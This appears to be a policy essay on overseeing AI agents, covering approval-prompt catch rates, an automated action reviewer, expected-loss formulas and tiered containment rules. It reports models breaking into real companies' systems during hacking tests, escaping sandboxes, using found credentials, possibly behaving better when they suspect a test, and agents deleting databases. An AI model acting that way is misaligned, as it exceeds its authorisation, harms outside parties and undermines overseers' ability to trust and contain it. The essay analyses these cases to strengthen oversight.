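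Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review actions more closely either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve with less scrutiny. These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't designed to be representative, and they can't show what causes what. They do give reason to doubt that warnings and training would help.

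Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve actions without close scrutiny for four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues think this may be because a comparison gives people something concrete to check.

*Looks Fine to Me* reports a similar result from an experiment in which 36 participants worked on Python tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed that something was wrong when the defect caused a visible failure, but they often missed it and remained confident when the code passed the available checks. Many did check something themselves, but their checks were too general to reveal the problem. If an agent mistakes a database for a test copy and asks to delete it, the person approving the request has equally little warning.

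### A higher catch rate with clearer requests

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach, more than four times the testers' rate in Anthropic's experiment.

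Yan described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and gave participants only 18 decisions. Either feature could explain the higher rate. The errors also differed, and some of Yan's were mild enough that participants may have been happy to allow them. In the group that reviewed every action, 88 percent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. A dangerous shell command is worse than either, but most people would find it harder to understand.

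Reducing the number of prompts was not enough by itself. Yan asked another group to set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. This group saw about 11 prompts per person instead of 18, but blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. Participants had approved nine in ten of the overreaching actions that went ahead. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already made the important decision, but the experiment cannot confirm that. Participants in every group reported similar levels of control, so asking people whether they feel in control is a poor test of oversight.

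Better prompts might still help. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that prompts make an action's consequences clear, including whether people can reverse it. They also warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since someone who has clicked "yes" 40 times may be tired. Software that learns from those clicks would permanently allow actions that the person approved without paying attention.

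### How the automated reviewer sorts actions

Auto mode applies more scrutiny to actions that could do more harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Typical actions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files; actions covered by a user's narrow permission rules | None |
| 2 | Editing files inside the project folder | None, because people can review the edits through version control |
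| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, files elsewhere on the computer | The automated reviewer |

In the third tier, the reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks when in doubt. If it would block the action, it reconsiders with more reasoning. It follows more than 20 rules, which cover actions such as irreversible deletion, switching off security logs, using credentials the agent happened to find, and skipping safety checks on shared systems.

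The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

An earlier test measured both kinds of mistake. On 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. On 52 real cases of overreach, it missed 17 percent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. The test also left out overreach that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later.

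In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. This is the kind of error to expect if overreach is mainly a problem of authorisation, as Qu and colleagues argue. The user is well placed to catch it, because they know what they meant by the request.

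Anthropic could make the reviewer stricter. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6 percent of the 52 cases, but it blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions. Users who got that many false alarms might well switch the reviewer off.

The 89 percent figure from the later experiment applies to clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an April version on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that that version missed 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation.

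According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and its engineers write that auto mode cannot simply replace careful human review there. That advice would have covered the deletions at Replit and PocketOS. It is consistent with the experiment's results only if people review these changes much more carefully than the testers did, which is more likely if they have few to review.

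### Older research on automation

Psychologists and engineers studied how people supervise machines long before AI agents existed. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises one influential finding by comparing automation to trees, which fall harder the taller they are. More automation improves performance while it works, but people cope worse when it fails, partly because they have lost track of what the system is doing.

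The main support is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and correlated that ranking with the ranking by performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine work, meaning that performance tended to be better with more automation. For work that people had to take over after a breakdown, performance tended to be worse with more automation, with an average correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments.

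The damage seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. That would be worrying for AI agents, which choose most of their own steps, but the result appears to be based on only two experiments.

Most of the participants were students doing simplified laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that those four showed little sign of the predicted pattern. The two researchers then tested licensed operating crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports that more automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and that their awareness of the situation improved.

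Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the simulated plant stuck, but the automated procedure system kept working, so the crews never had to cope without it. They also argue that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, rather than what the readings were, and that there may have been too few crews to reveal a difference. These objections are substantial, but the original finding still has little supporting evidence from experienced professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that its relevance to complex real work remains open.

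The older experiments also tested a different task from approval. Their participants had to take over after an obvious breakdown, whereas someone approving an agent's actions has to notice one bad request while everything appears to be working. This research is a reason to keep people in practice if they may have to take over, but direct tests of how often approvers catch bad requests are more useful for deciding whether an approval step works.

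### What these catch rates are worth

Under the review rule, a check is worth having if the loss it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose that 1 percent of an agent's actions are harmful errors and that each missed error costs $10,000. Without a check, the expected loss is $100 per action, so a check saves $1 per action for every 1 percent of errors it catches.

| Check | Catch rate | Loss avoided per action | Loss remaining |
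|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $5 | $95 |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | $13.60 | $86.40 |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 59.6% | $59.60 | $40.40 |
| Auto mode, on the same commands as the testers | 89% | $89 | $11 |

A $5 review by a tester late in the session would only break even. Overall, the same review would save more than it cost, but most of the loss would remain. Yan's figure isn't directly comparable because the errors were different, but it shows how much the value of human approval could vary with the design.

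Human approval adds less value once an automated reviewer is in place. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers added six catches out of 1,053, so their approval would have saved only another 57 cents per action, too little to justify a $5 review. If an error would cost $1 million, however, those six catches would be worth $57 per action. A weak human check can therefore be worth its cost on high-stakes changes, and a careful one would be worth considerably more.

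### What a legal duty of oversight should specify

If a law only required a person to approve risky actions, a careless reviewer would satisfy it, but an automated reviewer that caught far more errors would not. A duty based on results would instead set the share of harmful errors that oversight must stop, with a higher share where errors cost more. In the example above, oversight must catch 90 percent of errors to keep the expected loss to $10 per action. If each error cost only $1,000, no check would be necessary, because the expected loss would already be $10.

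Yin and colleagues proposed planting errors to keep reviewers attentive, and these errors could also measure the catch rate if the planted requests are harmless. Reviewers shouldn't know which requests are planted, and some of the planted requests should arrive late in a long session. The set should include ambiguous overreach as well as obviously destructive commands, since a reviewer may catch one much more often than the other. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 83 and 94 percent, so a company that must prove a 90 percent rate would need a better result or a larger test.

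The test should count errors in sessions where users have switched the checks off. Otherwise a product could pass because its approval prompts are excellent, even if they never appear in a quarter of its sessions. The test should also record how many safe actions the checks block, because frequent false alarms give people a reason to switch them off.

Testing on this scale would be a burden for a small business that uses somebody else's agent. Instead, the developer could pay an independent tester to evaluate the product once under its standard settings, and customers would need a new test only if they weakened those settings. The developer's own figures shouldn't be enough, for the same reason that someone else needs to repeat Anthropic's experiment.

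For irreversible or very costly actions, the law could still require a named person to decide. It should then specify what that person sees, including what the action will change, whether anyone can undo it and how it relates to the original request. It should also limit how many of these decisions one person makes in a session. If tests show that neither people nor software can catch enough errors, the agent shouldn't have permission to take the action.

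## When do limits on autonomy and permissions fail, and what must capability tests still decide?

Limits on autonomy and permissions fail when a system gets past them, or when the people running the system don't apply them. Both have happened at leading AI companies. Capability tests can show how much damage either failure would do and how strong the limits need to be, but they can't prevent the failures.

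### Four break-ins during tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, Anthropic searched for similar incidents in its own records, reviewing 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which models had entered the systems of real organisations.

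In each test, a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's computers. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But the model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests. Neither company knew the connection was open.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the activity.

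The search had missed a batch of records, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. By September it had changed its mind. Its later assessment describes two faults in the models themselves. One is biased reasoning, a tendency to explain away evidence that the internet was real. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

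The revision rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from some point in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real network made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, but the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It responded better to the edited evidence, and clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

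These incidents still count as accidents, because Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing anything beyond the assigned exercise. But a list of permissions would not have prevented them. The prompts described a barrier that did not exist, which is a different failure from Lemkin's code freeze, an instruction that nothing enforced. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Anthropic now asks testers to word a boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a fact about the environment.

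The conditions were unusual because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and reports that its new live monitors catch it reliably. Auto mode's reviewer would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

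### Willingness and ability

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports later tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for the more capable Mythos 5.2, so this behaviour does not simply increase with capability. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than most earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

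Training seems to strongly affect whether a model stays within its limits. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, and it behaved much worse than the company's public models or its earlier version. The two versions presumably had similar abilities, so a regulator would have learned little about the difference from a capability score.

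A model's capability matters more once it tries to escape its environment. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude needed only an open connection and basic techniques. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment by exploiting a flaw that its makers didn't know about. Checking the network settings would have stopped Anthropic's incidents, but probably not OpenAI's. A developer therefore needs to know which safeguards a model can break before deciding how to contain it.

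### A term for exceeded limits

The formula for expected accident loss covers errors inside a system's limits. A second term can cover the harm when a system exceeds them:

R = N × p × (1 − q) × L + K × x × D

K is the number of runs, where a run is one job from start to finish. The chance that the system exceeds its limits and does serious harm during a run is x, and D is the average loss when that happens.

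Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times, each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the limits, and exceeding them would cause a $50 million loss.

10,000 × 1/100,000 × $50 million = $5 million

This calculation doesn't depend on the system's formal permissions. Even if the company capped the loss from each permitted action at a few cents, the $5 million would remain. Limits on use therefore guarantee that the loss can't exceed N × L only while the system stays within those limits.

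A realistic value for x is hard to find. In Anthropic's first review, six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six hit the same company, and all six were hacking exercises, so the rate for ordinary work should be far lower. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a breach, and those runs would have to resemble real use closely enough for the result to apply.

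Extra barriers help, but less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, because one cause can defeat several barriers. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts will both fail once in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. If a model wrongly concludes that its situation isn't real, it may ignore an instruction in its prompt, and its reasoning may also mislead a monitor that reads it. A closed network connection works whatever the model concludes, so pairing it with either the instruction or the monitor protects better than pairing those two with each other.

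### When nobody has to apply the limits

In the cases so far, the people in charge wanted the limits to work. A developer that releases a model for download gives up control over those limits. Anyone who has the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run it without the developer's monitors, approval prompts or usage caps. Claude Code users often switch off permission checks, but Anthropic can at least change the product's default settings, which a developer can't do for a model that people have already downloaded.

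Once a model's weights are published, the developer can no longer require users to limit its autonomy or permissions, and neither can a regulator acting through the developer. Users can still set limits themselves. For example, a business that runs a downloaded model can give it read-only access to a database, and that restriction works as well as it would with any other model. But whoever decides whether to publish the weights has to assume that some users will run the model with full autonomy, broad permissions and no oversight. They also have to allow for later gains from sources other than the model itself, because nobody can recall the copies.

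Supporters of open models could fairly object that a rule built around the most careless user would block a good deal of harmless use. The objection is strong for a model whose worst accident is a wiped disk, since the owner bears most of the loss and can prevent it with a backup. But it is weak if tests show that the model could break into other people's systems, because those people never agreed to the risk.

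Theft of a model's weights creates the same situation as publishing them. Anthropic's security staff concluded in April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to work that included security, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. How much protection a model needs depends on what a thief could do with it, and a capability test is the natural way to find out.

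A model's abilities can be copied without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on the stronger model's outputs. Anthropic believes that illicit distillation of Claude happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards, Help Net Security reports. The company says the techniques it uses in Fable 5.2 reduce the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Even so, a developer cannot assume that its own restrictions will cover every system with its model's abilities.

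Approval prompts also don't prevent deliberate misuse. Honest and malicious people use the same model, and rules have to deal with both. To address this, Anthropic sells one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version for everyone, with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Capability tests guide this arrangement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

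Such safeguards can also be missing without anybody noticing, even when they look complete in a policy document. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, mentions an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, software that screens for dangerous requests. The post links the gap to a worse rating for the risk from known kinds of weapon.

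### Inside the developer, before release

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that the company runs before a release. Limits on use are hard to apply at this stage because developers remove safeguards to measure what the model can do without them, and because the model has the least track record then. Developers therefore need strong containment in place before they run the tests that determine how much containment a model needs.

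Ordinary work inside a laboratory raises the same problem. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists disclosures from the company's August report, including a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic is now building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. According to the company's *Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic harm from misaligned models is less likely in customers' use than in its internal use.

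A rule that begins at public release would miss how companies use models internally before then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as more promising than assessments of single models when they go on sale.

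### Pressure to loosen the limits

Safeguards that block legitimate work cost developers money, because customers can compare competing models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reprints a long defence of Anthropic's record by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei writes that the company has blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Catching nearly all such attempts means also refusing many honest biologists, and competitors advertise their looser limits to those customers. Amodei also notes that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but kept them from general release until June, and so probably lost much of its several-month lead.

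Amodei gave these examples in reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, so they show the company at its best. Calvin's own list included the removal of Anthropic's unilateral commitment to pause and a letter to Congress that attributed the summer's incidents to the misconfiguration. The company later walked back the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

But the account of the pressure is believable, because it describes a burden that every developer faces. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says it is unclear how far Anthropic would follow the rules it recommends for the whole industry if its rivals did not.

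The number of blocked requests alone doesn't show whether safeguards have improved or loosened. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. The classifier could be blocking fewer harmless requests by mistake, or it could be letting more dangerous ones through. An outsider could find out which by running both versions on the same set of dangerous and harmless requests.

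### Low risk because of limited ability

METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in October and agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

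The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. The review concerned catastrophes, so it doesn't show that Claude rarely causes smaller accidents, such as deleting databases.

If the review is right, the low rating will not last. In the formula, limited ability keeps D small and makes an attempt to get out less likely to succeed. As models improve, that protection weakens, and someone has to recognize when containment, monitoring or training must replace it. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how hard that is to judge. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

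The tests also have problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the decisions are good. For example, he agrees that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the higher biology threshold, but he wants to know what result would have crossed it.

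### A combined rule

A single rule can combine capability tests with limits on use. The test results determine how much containment a system needs and the highest level of autonomy that is justifiable for it. Within that maximum, the level depends on the stakes of the task and the system's reliability.

| What tests show the system could do outside its limits | Containment | Highest defensible autonomy |
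|---|---|---|
| Little harm beyond its own workspace | Ordinary access controls | Any level |
| Enter poorly protected systems | A closed network that someone checks before use, and a monitor that can block actions | Unsupervised in a sealed environment; elsewhere, a person approves consequential steps |
| Break out of well-built barriers | Several barriers that work in different ways, which outsiders have tried to break | Unsupervised only behind those barriers; elsewhere, approval and a cap on the number of runs |
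| Defeat every barrier available | Nothing is sufficient | None |

Here, greater capability calls for more containment, and the maximum autonomy falls if that containment isn't available. At ExxonMobil, by contrast, a higher capability rating permits more autonomy because the system can manage a harder job. Both considerations can apply at once, since a system may be good enough to work alone and still too dangerous to leave uncontained.

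The last row amounts to a capability ceiling, like the cautious ceiling between the strong and very strong systems. In every other row, the test results act as thresholds, and a developer who builds better barriers can give a system more freedom.

Under this rule, if a test underestimates a model's abilities, the barriers will be too weak and nobody will know. Developers can reduce this risk by moving up a row whenever they can't rule out the higher ability, as OpenAI did with Astra. Overestimating a model costs money, because a sealed environment also prevents useful work, but it doesn't reduce safety.

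### One system in two uses

Suppose tests place a model in the third row, and it could cause a loss of $50 million if it exceeded its limits. A company wants to use the model to write code on a copy of its software and to change its live payment system. The company will tolerate an expected loss of $200,000 a year from each use. All figures are illustrative.

The company can isolate the coding work because it needs no internet access or live data. The payment work needs both, which leaves fewer barriers and makes a breach ten times as likely.

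| | Code on a sealed copy | Changes to live payments |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per year | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of exceeding limits, per job | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected loss from exceeded limits | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Harmful errors within limits | 1% of jobs | 1% of jobs |
| Share of errors caught | 0 | 90% |
| Loss per missed error | $20 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss within limits | $2,000 | $50,000 |
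| Total expected loss | $52,000 | $100,000 |

The model can write code without supervision, because a bad draft does little damage and the barriers keep the larger danger within the company's tolerance. For payments, a person or an automated reviewer has to check each change before it takes effect. Checking alone would not be enough at 10,000 jobs a year, because the expected loss from exceeded limits would be $500,000 even if reviewers caught every ordinary error. The company therefore also has to cap the number of jobs at 2,000 a year, the most its tolerance allows at an expected loss of $100 per job.

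If the tests had shown a much weaker model that could do only $100,000 of damage outside its limits, the expected loss from exceeded limits would drop to 10 cents per payment job. The tolerance would then allow nearly 4,000 jobs with the same checks, and the company could drop the sealed environment for coding. The tasks are the same, so an assessment of stakes alone could not have justified either decision.

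Nobody can measure a chance of 1 in 10 million by counting breaches, because that would take about 30 million clean runs. The company would have to estimate it from how often the model tries to get out and how often each barrier fails. That estimate could easily be ten times too low, and correcting it would raise the total for the coding work to $502,000. This is a good reason to use the broad categories in the rule and to leave a wide margin.

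### What each party would have to check

Developers would have to find a safe way to learn what a model can do without its safeguards. Anthropic's new practices for outside testers are a reasonable start. Before an evaluation, the tester lets the model look for weaknesses in the sealed environment, under close supervision and without internet access. The tester also confirms that the exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for other routes. During the test, a monitor compares the model's actions with the permitted scope and ends any run that goes beyond it.

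A separate test should measure how often the model tries to exceed its limits when it has something to gain. Anthropic got no warning of the summer's incidents from its earlier tests. When it later simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did similar things about 30 percent of the time. Developers should also publish which test result would move a model into a higher category, and regularly test their safeguards with harmless requests that should be blocked. Such a check might have found the classifier gap in days.

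Deployers can't test whether a model could discover unknown flaws, so they would rely on the developer's category, but they can check whether their own set-up provides the containment that category requires. Somebody has to try the network connection and the database credentials rather than rely on their descriptions in the configuration file or the prompt. Deployers also have the best information on error rates and losses in their own work, which the developer never sees. A business that downloads a model takes on more responsibility, because no developer is monitoring its use or updating the safeguards.

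Regulators would have to verify both sets of checks, and at present they depend heavily on what companies choose to share. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outside evaluators get access at the companies' discretion. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and the company then redacted the most important evidence. Its reason, that publication would help competitors speed up, is plausible, but a regulator could read such material in confidence.

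An inspector should be able to choose which records to examine. Anthropic's own search missed its fourth incident, which the company found only because it was assembling transcripts for somebody else to read. Regulators would also need authority over tests and internal use, and would have to hold competing developers to the same minimum containment so that careful companies don't lose customers to careless ones. They would have to finish checking a downloadable model before the developer publishes its weights.
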